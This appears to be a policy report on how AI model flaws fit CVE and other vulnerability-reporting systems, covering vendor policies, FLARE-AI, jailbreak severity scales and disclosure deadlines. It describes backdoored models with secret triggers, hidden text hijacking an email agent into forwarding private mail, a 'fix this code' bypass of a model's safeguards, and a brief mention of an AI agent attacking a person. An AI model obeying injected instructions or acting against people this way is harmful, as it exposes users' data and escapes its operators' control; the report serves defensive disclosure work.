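NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model is a file of numbers that other software loads and runs. On this view, if somebody steals a model by sending it thousands of questions, the service should have limited the number of questions. If a model file runs malicious code when it loads, the fault is in the file format or the program that opened it. If a jailbreak works, the application should have detected it or limited the damage.

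NVIDIA suggests asking two questions before giving a model an identifier:

1. Has the model failed at its intended job of turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA argues against CVE records for nearly every kind of attack on models, because all models are vulnerable to these attacks and a separate record for each model would repeat a well-known fact without giving anyone a fix to install.

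Backdoored models are the one exception. Someone who tampers with a model's training data can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until it meets a secret trigger. The poisoned file differs from a clean one, so users can check whether they have it and stop using it. NVIDIA accepts that such a file may deserve a CVE identifier, although it usually prefers other ways of checking where a model came from. The CVE rules also allow CNAs to treat a product that someone has modified to make it malicious as a vulnerability.

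NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents a little at a time. The database works as designed, and the application is at fault for letting a stranger send it commands. This is a good comparison for a service that allows unlimited questions, but it is less convincing for prompt injection, which can't be completely fixed the way SQL injection can. The developer of the email agent could have required approval before the agent forwarded anything, but could not have made the model ignore the hidden text every time.

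The answer to NVIDIA's question about the model's job also depends on how one describes the job. If the job is to turn an input into an output, a model that follows hidden instructions has still done it. But if its provider trained it to resist such instructions and advertised that it does, customers could reasonably see a repeatable failure as a breach of an implied security policy, and the CVE definition includes such breaches.

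NVIDIA is more persuasive about whether an identifier would help users. A CVE record lists versions as affected or unaffected. In the contest that OpenClaw's maintainers cite, one model resisted attacks far better than another, but both were affected. To list a model as unaffected, a CNA would have to choose an acceptable rate of successful attacks, and the model's rate would change as attackers found better prompts.

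### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, so it is normally the first to decide on any request about them. Its policy of 20 November 2025 excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or content, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels (OpenAI, 2025). It generally assigns identifiers for vulnerabilities in software it distributes, especially if users have to do something to fix them. It generally does not assign them for problems on its own servers, and never for misconfigurations.

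A weakness in a hosted OpenAI model would therefore probably get no identifier, even if OpenAI agreed it was a security problem. The company can fix its own servers without help from customers, and alerting them to a problem that no longer exists would waste their time.

But customers sometimes need to act after such a repair, for example by checking whether their agents had already leaked mail. Under the CVE rules, a CNA should publish a vulnerability and give it an identifier if other people need to act or assess their own risk. If the CVE record included the dates of the problem, customers would know which weeks to check.

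*Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. Its scope covers the software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. "Services" could include hosted models, but that doesn't settle whether their behaviour counts. Under the rules, CNAs should assign identifiers even for products that no longer receive repairs. If somebody today reported a flaw like the one in Anthropic's archived SQLite program, the company could publish a record without writing a patch.

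### A vulnerability shared by a whole class of models

CERT/CC had to consider these questions in 2020, when it published a notice about classifiers trained by gradient descent. It numbered the notice VU#425163 but did not assign a CVE identifier. Spring and colleagues, who worked at the same institute, then examined what would have happened if it had.

They applied the CVE rules of the time to gradient descent. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no supplier could confirm that it had a vulnerability. But people who use a classifier expect it to make only a certain share of mistakes, and an attacker who can force mistakes breaks that expectation. The number of identifiers depended on whether there was a safe way to use the method. If there was, each product that failed to use it got its own identifier. Otherwise, a single identifier covered every product. Nobody knew a safe way to train a classifier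 by gradient descent, so the rules pointed to a single identifier. The current rules make the same distinction.

Several people at CERT/CC still disliked the result. They thought the problem was a general weakness that belonged in CWE. Many organisations require their staff to fix anything with a CVE identifier promptly, and this problem had no complete fix. The usual severity score was also of little use because it reflects the worst reasonable outcome. A classifier might be steering a car, so the problem scored 10 out of 10.

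A CVE identifier would not have supplied the missing list of whom to warn. Spring and colleagues add that no such list existed for particular trained models either, and that some companies might object to a CVE record because it would show competitors which algorithms they use. They hoped an identifier might at least get machine-learning researchers and security teams to talk to each other.

A single identifier for prompt injection in all language models would have the same drawbacks. It would apply to every agent, possibly forever, and operators would soon learn to ignore the alert.

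### The case for identifiers for some models

An identifier for one trained model can be more useful than one for a whole method. Spring and colleagues give the example of a T-shirt whose printed pattern stopped two well-known models from detecting its wearer. Someone who relied on either model could respond to that particular threat, for instance by switching to infrared cameras, which a printed pattern is much less likely to fool.

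They also expected drawbacks. Researchers might stop sharing models if a CVE record looked like a black mark against their work. Every released model might have open records from its first day, because nobody knew how to protect a model against an attacker who understood its defences. But they estimated that identifiers for models would add no more than several hundred records a year. CVE received 48,171 records in 2025, so the number alone would be manageable.

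The CVE Program has never excluded AI models. Its board examined sample AI problems at a workshop in spring 2024. According to the CVE Program (2024), participants concluded that nothing prevented CNAs from assigning identifiers to vulnerabilities in large language models. Under the program's rules, CNAs that cannot reach a clear decision are to assign an identifier, so that people at least have a name for the problem.

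The case for CVE records is much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones, which the provider can fix for everyone. Someone who has downloaded a model keeps the old file until they replace it, and the developer doesn't know who they are. If the developer releases a corrected version, this is very similar to an ordinary software update. The CVE record could include the old file's hash, and a program such as Ollama could check the files on the user's computer against it and show a warning if one matches.

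A record could sometimes help the customers of a hosted model too, because providers often keep several versions available at once. If some hidden text reliably hijacked agents on one version but not on its replacement, an operator could switch. An outside scanner cannot tell which model an agent uses, but the framework can read the name from its settings. NVIDIA's objection about unhelpful records would not apply here, because the problem is specific to one version and the user can act on it.

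### The working group's draft guidance

CNAs have had little official help with these decisions. The CVE Program set up an AI Working Group in August 2024. *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security vendor Zafran, reports the group's early conclusion that a prompt injection that only gets past a filter would generally not qualify for an identifier, but one that leads to a familiar security problem, such as the exposure of personal data, could.

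In January 2025, the CVE Board (2025) heard that the group was writing a document on the programme's position. By 1 October, a draft playbook existed for organisations that release products containing AI, and the CVE Board (2025) discussed whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. The draft covered prompt injection and vulnerabilities in the way programs load model files. The group stressed that most problems are in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves, a view close to NVIDIA's. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

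The August 2026 rules clarified that CNAs should not count it as a vulnerability when someone gets past a detection method that is well known to be imperfect, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific mistake. Most jailbreaks would not count, because no safety filter catches everything. Anthropic's first safeguards on Fable 5, which users could bypass with the request to "fix this code", are harder to classify. One CNA might see this bypass as an ordinary gap in an imperfect filter, and another as a specific mistake that Anthropic could correct.

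The email agent's leak could qualify under the group's early test because it exposes personal data. The record would probably name the framework or the mail tool, and only if one of them was at fault. If the operator's settings caused the leak, nobody would assign an identifier.

### Vulnerabilities that AI finds, and products without a clear owner

The CVE Program is also testing new rules for AI companies that search for vulnerabilities in other people's software. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* will run for six months, followed by a review. The pilot covers who may assign identifiers and does not change what counts as a vulnerability.

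A company in the pilot may not assign an identifier for a product whose supplier is a CNA. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company has to work with that one where possible. Otherwise it contacts the supplier, who may choose a CNA. If the supplier isn't a CNA and no other CNA has acted after 72 hours, the company can assign the identifier and publish the record itself.

This prevents an unresponsive supplier from blocking a record indefinitely, but three days is very short for volunteers. The maintainer of a small agent framework could return from a long weekend to find a public record of a flaw that has no fix. The pilot provides some protection by requiring companies to have a person check each finding, notify maintainers before publishing, and suggest a fix where possible. Companies also need a documented process for coordinated disclosure of anything above low severity.

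The pilot may not help much with exposed agents. A company should not assign an identifier to a weakness that affects only installations the supplier does not support. OpenClaw's policy excludes agents that operators have exposed to the public internet, so a weakness that matters only for those agents might never get a record, even though researchers have found tens of thousands of such agents.

At the July forum, Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools are finding vulnerabilities in abandoned projects and in small components that other software relies on, where it may be unclear which CNA should assign the identifier. CNAs of last resort then have to decide from incomplete technical information, he said. They depend on suppliers to confirm the details, but many suppliers are overloaded. Several of these CNAs may have to agree on who will handle a case, and they may need to transfer the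 record if the responsible owner turns up later.

CVE therefore works better than most systems when a maintainer is missing, because someone else can publish the record, but publishing it does not fix the flaw. If the email agent ran on an abandoned framework, the most a record could do is lead the agent's operator to stop using that framework.

Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 serious vulnerabilities that notable organisations published in July 2026, roughly five times the highest monthly count before April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Many other findings never become CVE records, or have not yet. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 that maintainers had fixed. The findings had led to 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, with some vulnerabilities in both. An operator whose tools check only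 CVE would miss any vulnerability published only on GitHub.

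## What other systems record AI flaws, and whom do they alert?

Someone who finds a flaw that doesn't qualify for a CVE record can report it elsewhere. AI companies have their own reporting forms, and several public databases collect reports of flaws and incidents involving any company's products. Most of these systems either alert the company that made the model or publish the report. None seems to have a way to reach the operator of a particular agent.

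### A survey of 12 reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems before building FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting AI flaws. Their sample included forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, security bodies such as CERT/CC, and public databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. The security researchers among them tried early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had found in real systems.

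The study identified five problems:

- Finders often don't know where to report. Many AI researchers had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC.
- Each system accepts different kinds of flaw and sorts them into different categories.
- The forms ask for very different amounts of information. One has 53 fields and another has seven. Recipients want detail, while finders warned that long forms would put people off.
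- Recipients rarely pass reports on. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for sharing them, but there is little sign that AI developers tell competitors whose models may have the same weakness.
- Few forms give guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children. A finder who attaches the evidence could be committing a crime.

Of these systems, only Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's accept anonymous reports, so a finder who fears a lawsuit has few options. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said they need to know this to decide which reports are urgent.

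### How FLARE-AI sends one report to several recipients

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form stops and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a finder with more to report can fill in up to 30.

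The finder can then download the report and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy, or have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators. The report is machine-readable, so FLARE-AI can convert it for other systems, such as CERT/CC's.

When the finder names a model, FLARE-AI automatically adds its developer to the list of recipients. Testers pointed out that finders sometimes can't name the system, so the form now has an "unknown" option. A report marked "unknown" can still go to recipients who handle the type of flaw reported, such as CERT/CC for a security vulnerability. But FLARE-AI can't identify the developer without a model name, so the finder has to guess who that is.

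The person who found the email agent's weakness could use FLARE-AI to send the random string given to the agent to all the main model providers with one form instead of several. The form also has an optional field for a session identifier, which lets a developer find a conversation in its logs, but someone who has only exchanged emails with an agent won't have that identifier.

The recipients that Longpre and colleagues describe do not include operators, so a finder who doesn't know the operator still depends on a provider or coordinator to forward the warning.

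Sending a report widely is also risky. FLARE-AI avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws, but every recipient has a copy, and some publish what they receive. That risk may be worth taking for a general weakness in a popular model, but a report that a particular address leaks private mail should go to as few people as possible until somebody has reached the operator.

Several organisations have committed to receiving reports from FLARE-AI. Tests with researchers helped remove confusing questions, but Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

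### Coordinated flaw disclosure and its pilot

Sending a report to the right company doesn't help if the company denies that there is a flaw. Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure in 2024 partly to settle such disagreements. A company can dismiss a valid report by claiming that the mistakes are within the model's normal error rate, and outsiders can't check that claim. A finder can also collect a few damning examples that reveal little about how the model usually behaves.

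Their proposal starts with the model card, a document that describes a model. An extended card would state the model's purpose and limits, and any unexpected behaviour outside that description would count as a flaw. Longpre and colleagues instead define a flaw by whether somebody could violate a policy. An automated check would help reproduce the finder's results, and an independent panel would decide disputed cases.

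A developer could try to avoid responsibility by describing the model's purpose narrowly. The proposal therefore allows the scope to grow when many people use a model in a way its developer did not foresee. This would be useful for agents. If thousands of people let a model handle their email unattended, its provider could no longer dismiss a report just because the model card never mentioned that use.

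The organisers of a public testing event at the 2024 DEF CON security conference tried the idea. Participants received detailed model cards, submitted reports with statistical evidence through a special platform, and could have disputes settled by a panel. Longpre and colleagues conclude that structured testing by outsiders is feasible on a large scale. But the email agent has no model card, and its operator, the only person who knows exactly what it is supposed to do, is unlikely to write one.

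### Subscribing to reports by model or type of harm

Cattell and colleagues also wanted a counterpart to CVE for flaws in models, and a standard list of uses for models. If every report used the same labels, operators could subscribe to the reports that concerned them, such as those about one version of a model or about agents that leak private email. Operators would then receive warnings without having to identify themselves to the people who found the flaws.

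Parts of this now exist. FLARE-AI's reports record the model, its version and the type of harm in a standard form. Its design also lets recipient organisations get immediate notices and filter the reports they retrieve. These features are for developers, coordinators and databases, but a framework maintainer could also use them to show relevant warnings on each operator's control page.

Subscriptions by model would probably produce too many warnings for a popular model, and most would not apply to a given agent. Subscriptions by type of harm would be more useful to the email agent's operator, who could learn that other agents were forwarding mail and check their own agent's settings. Attackers could also subscribe, so the service would have to leave out the details of unfixed flaws or check who was receiving them.

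Companies may also exchange reports privately. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance plans to set up a Shared AI Findings Exchange. The alliance had more than 120 members by August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). If only members receive the findings, someone running an agent at home will learn of a finding only if a member passes it on.

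### What public databases record

Four public systems come up often in discussions of AI flaws. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and the AI Incident Database publish entries about any company's products. MITRE, which runs CVE, also maintains ATLAS, which documents attacks on AI systems and the methods behind them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The table uses the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, who examined these systems between July and September 2025. The last column is an inference from what each system records.

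| System | What it records | Who can submit | Who learns of a report | Could an operator find their own agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, failures and harms, under security, ethics or performance | Anyone, but not anonymously | Readers of the database | Probably only by searching for the product or model |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, mainly from news reports | Anyone, including anonymously | Readers of the database | Yes, if the news coverage identified the agent |
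| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems | Anyone, but not anonymously | Organisations with which MITRE shares reports | Unlikely, though a similar attack might be listed |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards | No public form when the study looked | Readers, and governments that share information | Yes, if the incident was public and identifiable |

The OECD has also developed a common format for incident reports. The Netherlands and other countries already use it to share information internally.

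An operator has to search these databases to find an entry, and careless operators seldom will. The AI agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had a distinctive account name and a lot of press coverage, so its operator could easily have recognised an entry about it. Nobody has written about the email agent's leaks, and an entry might say that an agent built on a particular framework forwarded private messages, which could describe thousands of agents.

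Some reporting forms ask for the network address where the finder saw the problem. Publishing that address would help the operator recognise the agent, but it would also show attackers where to find it. A database could keep the address private and let operators check for reports about their agents. Have I Been Pwned, a website that collects data from security breaches, offers a similar check for people's email addresses.

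The database would then have to confirm that the person asking runs the agent. An operator with their own domain could prove they control it by changing its records. An operator who uses a commercial mailbox would need help from the mailbox company. Emailing a code to the agent's address would not be safe, because an attacker might persuade the agent to reveal it.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

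A warning is more likely to get attention if the recipient can see how serious the problem is. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale in July 2026 to help AI developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities. Assessors score each one on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
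|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack it works for | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and a lot of human work | The model does most of the work |
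| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

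Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak or if the model has revealed a new critical vulnerability in widely used software. The ban on lowering the level should make it harder for a company to play down a jailbreak of its own model, although the company could still give the jailbreak low scores on the four axes.

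Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a component that many programs use to keep logs. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would be serious. If someone used a jailbreak to make a model find it today, the level would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it and attackers would gain nothing. The floor presumably applies only to a single assessment, since a later one can produce a lower level.

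This makes sense as a measure of what a jailbreak adds to attackers' abilities, but not of how much danger their victims are in. A server that still runs the old logging component is as vulnerable to Log4Shell as it was in 2021, and probably easier to attack now that the tools are common.

The email agent's weakness would score very low, if the scale applied to it at all. The hidden text gives an attacker one person's private mail but no new hacking skills, so the capability gain would probably be zero. CJS-0 would be a reasonable answer to Anthropic's question, but the operator should turn off automatic forwarding immediately despite the low score.

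Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) makes a related criticism of the outline Anthropic published in June. It points out that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous when a model can act on a company's live systems than when it only answers customers' questions. The article also warns that people may not trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates. Its author would prefer that an industry body such as OWASP maintain it, and acknowledges being a founding member of OWASP's scoring project. Anthropic has invited comments, and on 22 November 2026 its page still described the scale as an early draft.

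### OWASP's score for agents

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common security risks in web applications, takes the agent's surroundings into account. It starts with the score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual 0-to-10 rating for software vulnerabilities, and adds points for features of the agent that could make the damage worse.

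The assessor gives each of ten features a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They include whether the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it remembers earlier sessions, and whether it can change its own instructions or code. The calculation is:

added risk = (10 − CVSS score) × (total of the ten features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (CVSS score + added risk) × mitigation factor

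The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the email agent's vulnerability has a CVSS score of 7.0 and the finder has shown that it can be exploited. The next table compares two operators whose agents differ only in whether a person must approve each forwarded message. For simplicity, approval does not change the CVSS score in this example. The scores for the ten features are illustrative.

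| | Agent forwards mail freely | A person approves each forward |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the ten features | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Added risk | 3 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 1.60 | 3 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 1.31 |
| Mitigation factor | 1 | 0.67 |
| Final score | 8.6, high | 5.6, medium |

AIVSS therefore comes much closer than the CJS scale to measuring the danger to one operator's instance. But most of the difference between these scores comes from the mitigation factor. Without it, requiring approval would lower the score only from 8.6 to 8.3, even though approval could prevent the leak. OWASP says its contributors agreed on 0.67 as a provisional value, which will need adjusting when organisations report how well their protections work.

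The score also depends on facts that an outside finder usually doesn't have. Someone who knew only that the CVSS score was 7.0 and that the attack worked could justify any result from 4.7 to 9.9, depending on what they assumed about the agent's features and protections. OWASP advises assessors to assume weak protections unless someone can demonstrate better ones, which narrows the range to 7.0–9.9. This is sensible, but outsiders who follow it will tend to overstate the risk from carefully run agents.

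An operator can use the scoring system more easily because they can look up the agent's settings. OWASP gives the example of a vulnerability that scores 2.1 under CVSS but 7.1 when the score includes the agent's features. In such cases, it recommends restricting the agent's tools or requiring more human oversight instead of focusing on a software patch. This is good advice for the email agent, but somebody must first tell its operator about the vulnerability.

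*OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) gives 19 March as the release date for version 0.8, which appears to be the latest. OWASP's team is also adapting a method for deciding how urgently to act by answering a series of questions. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA already requires US federal agencies to use such a method instead of deadlines based on CVSS scores, because those scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a vulnerability or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet.

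### The Cloud Security Alliance's plans

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, wants to improve how agent-specific vulnerabilities are handled. In April 2026 it announced that the CVE Program had authorised it as a CNA. Its initial scope as a CNA covers only vulnerabilities in its own software tools, according to its *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026). TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls* also describes the scope as narrow.

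The CVE Program has approved the alliance as a CNA, but the announcement does not give it authority over agents in general. The alliance's AI foundation is working with existing CNAs on how to coordinate reports about agents and fill gaps in the CVE system. For now, reports about agents should still go to the framework's maintainers or a coordinator.

A CNA with a wider scope could help small agent frameworks whose maintainers have little experience with vulnerability reports. Its staff would know how to tell a defect in the framework from a model's tendency to follow hidden text, and might notice when reports about different agents had the same cause. It would partly duplicate the work of the CNAs of last resort. The alliance could offer something those CNAs don't by keeping a list of contacts at hosting companies, mailbox companies and model providers, and asking them to forward warnings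 about individual agents. It would not need further authority from the CVE Program to do that.

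## Should a flaw be published when the operator cannot be warned?

If no hosting company, provider or coordinator will pass on a private warning, publication may be the only way left to reach an unknown operator. But attackers can read it too, and many look for such news every day, while a careless operator doesn't. The risk depends on what the finder publishes. A description of a general weakness, or of a product flaw that already has a fix, usually helps operators more than attackers. Publishing the address of one vulnerable agent usually helps attackers more.

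### What the finder could publish

The person who found the email agent's weakness could warn the public about agents that can forward mail without approval. Attackers would learn little, because similar attacks such as EchoLeak are already public. An operator who read the warning could check the agent's settings the same day.

If the flaw comes from a defect or an unsafe default in the framework, the finder can publish that cause together with the version that fixes it, which is how coordinated disclosure normally ends. This is riskier than publishing a general description, because attackers can compare the old code with the new, work out the attack and look for machines that have not been updated. Without a fix the risk is much greater, and publication makes sense mainly if operators can protect themselves in some other way, such as by removing the agent's access to a tool.

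Naming the instance means publishing the flaw along with the agent's email or IP address. An attacker can use both immediately, whereas the operator first has to come across them. Naming is easier to justify if attackers are already exploiting the agent, because they gain less from the announcement and other people learn to stop writing to the agent. Even then, the finder should leave out the hidden text.

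A public appeal like Scott Shambaugh's, which only asks the operator to get in touch, may still expose the agent to attack. If a security researcher asks who runs a particular email agent, attackers may guess why and try the usual prompt injections on it.

### Deadlines when nobody replies

Three current policies allow publication when the recipient of a report does not respond: CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The OpenAI and Anthropic policies cover vulnerabilities that the companies find in other people's software.

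| Policy | Usual timing | If the recipient doesn't respond | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the report, with or without a fix | Tries to alert companies further down the supply chain, sends a reminder, then publishes | Sooner if attackers are exploiting the flaw; later if the repair means changing a standard or the core of an operating system |
| OpenAI | No fixed deadline; usually waits for consent | May publish, or inform a coordinator or government agency | Active exploitation, a legal duty, or the protection of users or the public |
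| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest, or when a fix comes out if that is sooner | Goes to a coordinator after 15 days and publishes at the deadline | 7 days if attackers are exploiting the flaw; 14 extra days for a maintainer who is making progress |

Anthropic keeps its earlier 90-day deadline for flaws it reports before 2027. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) gives vendors 120 days, so the time a vendor gets depends heavily on who finds the flaw. Thirty days will often be too short for volunteers. Anthropic knew of fixes for only about an eighth of the vulnerabilities it had reported to open-source projects by early November, though some of those reports must have been recent.

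The shorter deadline also fits badly with CERT/CC's. If a maintainer ignores a report of a critical flaw, Anthropic will turn to a coordinator on day 15 and aim to publish on day 30. CERT/CC normally plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor. Unless Anthropic adjusts its date, which its policy allows, the coordinator will have about two weeks to find someone Anthropic could not reach.

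CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives a finder who has no contact for the vendor two options: publish alone or ask a coordinator to keep trying. It adds that hard-to-reach vendors often become easier to reach after a vulnerability or two becomes public. CERT/CC waits longer if a vendor has replied before. Its *Somebody Stops Replying* counts a vendor as unresponsive after at least two weeks of silence, if an agreed publication date has also passed or the vendor's last reply was at least six weeks ago. CERT/CC recommends sending even an unresponsive vendor a copy a few days before publication.

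A developer that doesn't reply may still have worked on a fix. In 2015, Ammar Askar published a flaw in the game Minecraft after its developer, Mojang, had twice ignored his requests for news. He assumed Mojang had done nothing, but it had attempted a fix without testing it against his demonstration, which still crashed the server. Askar later wrote that a final warning would probably have been in order. An agent's operator might likewise fix a flaw without replying, and the finder could check only by attacking the agent again.

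CERT/CC publishes on a schedule partly because finders who see no responsible disclosure may publish on their own to force vendors to act. The threat of publication works on a company that has received the report and has customers to lose. An operator who never received a warning doesn't know about the deadline, so it only limits how long the finder waits for a hosting company or model provider to forward the message.

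None of these policies covers the operator of a single installation. OpenAI's is the most flexible, since it allows publication where giving notice "may be futile". But it is meant for notifying vendors and open-source maintainers, so it is a poor justification for naming somebody's agent. CERT/CC has a more useful practice of sharing information, before publication, with trusted parties who can contribute to a solution. For an agent, these could include the hosting company and the model provider.

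### What happened after publication

Flowise is an open-source program for building AI agents by dragging and connecting blocks. When a user connected it to an outside MCP server, Flowise ran part of the settings as code without checking it, so an attacker could run commands on the machine and read its files. The flaw, CVE-2025-59528, has the maximum severity score of 10. The maintainers fixed it in version 3.0.6 in September 2025. In April 2026, VulnCheck reported the first attempts to exploit it.

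VulnCheck also supplied the figure of 12,000 to 15,000 instances cited in accounts of the case. The figure covers copies of Flowise that anyone on the internet could reach, whatever their version. SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs* notes that it is unclear how many run vulnerable versions. According to Flowise's advisory, an attacker also needs an API token, so some outdated copies may not be exploitable by everyone who can reach them.

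Flowise is weak evidence that publication fails, because VulnCheck would have counted the same number of reachable instances even if nine out of ten operators had updated. To measure the effect of publication, a researcher would have to record each instance's version before and after the announcement. Caitlin Condon, VulnCheck's vice president of security research, said that defenders had had more than six months to install the fix. That is a fair criticism of a company with a security team, but an operator who never saw the advisory had no reason to install it.

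Publication can also reach operators through an organisation they belong to. The University of Toronto, for example, issued a notice about OpenClaw. Someone who runs an agent at home may have no organisation to warn them.

### Whether secrecy before a fix still works

An embargo is a period in which the people who know about a vulnerability agree to keep it secret while they prepare a fix. In 2026, open-source maintainers disagreed about whether embargoes still protect anyone now that AI tools help many people find the same vulnerability at about the same time. The question matters for unknown operators because they normally hear nothing until the embargo ends.

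Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, started the argument on 28 April on oss-security, a public mailing list. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop using embargoes for such reports. The next day, Stanley gave practical reasons for dropping embargoes. Coordinators were handling so many private reports that accidents were breaking embargoes early, and developers were asking public AI services for help with fixes that were still secret. More people could also help if a report was public from the start.

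Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel maintainer, went further in the same discussion, writing that "embargoes now play against security" because users stay exposed for as long as maintainers wait (Tarreau, 2026). Several maintainers had received reports of the same flaw from different people. Bachmeyer (2026), another participant, quotes Clemens Lang of Red Hat, whose team received duplicate reports from independent groups while the first was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer, saw duplicates within the few days it takes to add a fix. Bachmeyer argues that an honest second finder will send the maintainers a duplicate report, but a criminal one will attack users while the maintainers are still keeping the flaw secret.

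Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, took the same view, writing that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*). In *Documentation* (2026), an exchange on the kernel's mailing list, Tarreau called this "99.9% true" and mentioned up to three reports of one issue within two days, but still wanted an exception for people who had used their own skill to guide the tool.

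*Security bugs*, the Linux kernel's official bug-reporting instructions, now tells finders to treat any bug they found with AI help as public. They should not post a working demonstration, but they can say they have one and send it privately if a maintainer asks. For bugs that are still secret, the developers will hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

Other participants wanted to keep private reporting. Holt (2026), who works on the small operating system MidnightBSD, pointed out that other people with AI tools could find the same flaw, but that this "doesn't mean they are actually looking", especially in a small project. A volunteer with a day job cannot repair anything during working hours. Holt asked for a few days to make repairs, not 90, and for a suggested patch from anyone who publishes at once.

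ROI AI (2026), a company that had reported about a dozen issues to OpenStack, wrote that Stanley had not called any of them duplicates. It objected to OpenStack making one of the serious issues public. It also said it was using language models to collect the security clues that engineers leave in bug reports and code reviews, and that openness made this much easier.

Stanley's colleagues gave three more arguments for embargoes. Some companies' contracts forbid AI providers to learn from what employees type. New information takes about six months to get into a public model, longer than OpenStack's 90-day maximum embargo. Searching for vulnerabilities with AI takes time and money. The first two are reasons to worry less about a secret leaking through a model, but they don't address the evidence that other people find the same flaw independently. Stanley settled on avoiding embargoes unless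 necessary.

Evidence from August complicates both positions. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. About ten minutes after a patch was opened for discussion, Madhavapeddy's website began to receive requests designed to reach files outside the public part of the site. Automated scanners send such requests to websites all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. The stronger evidence is that Madhavapeddy's own agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy used DeepSeek V4 Pro.

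People can pick up such clues too. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes how Hyunwoo Kim shared a Linux patch publicly but told only a closed group of security engineers why it mattered. Somebody else noticed the patch, realised what it was for and said so in public, which ended the embargo.

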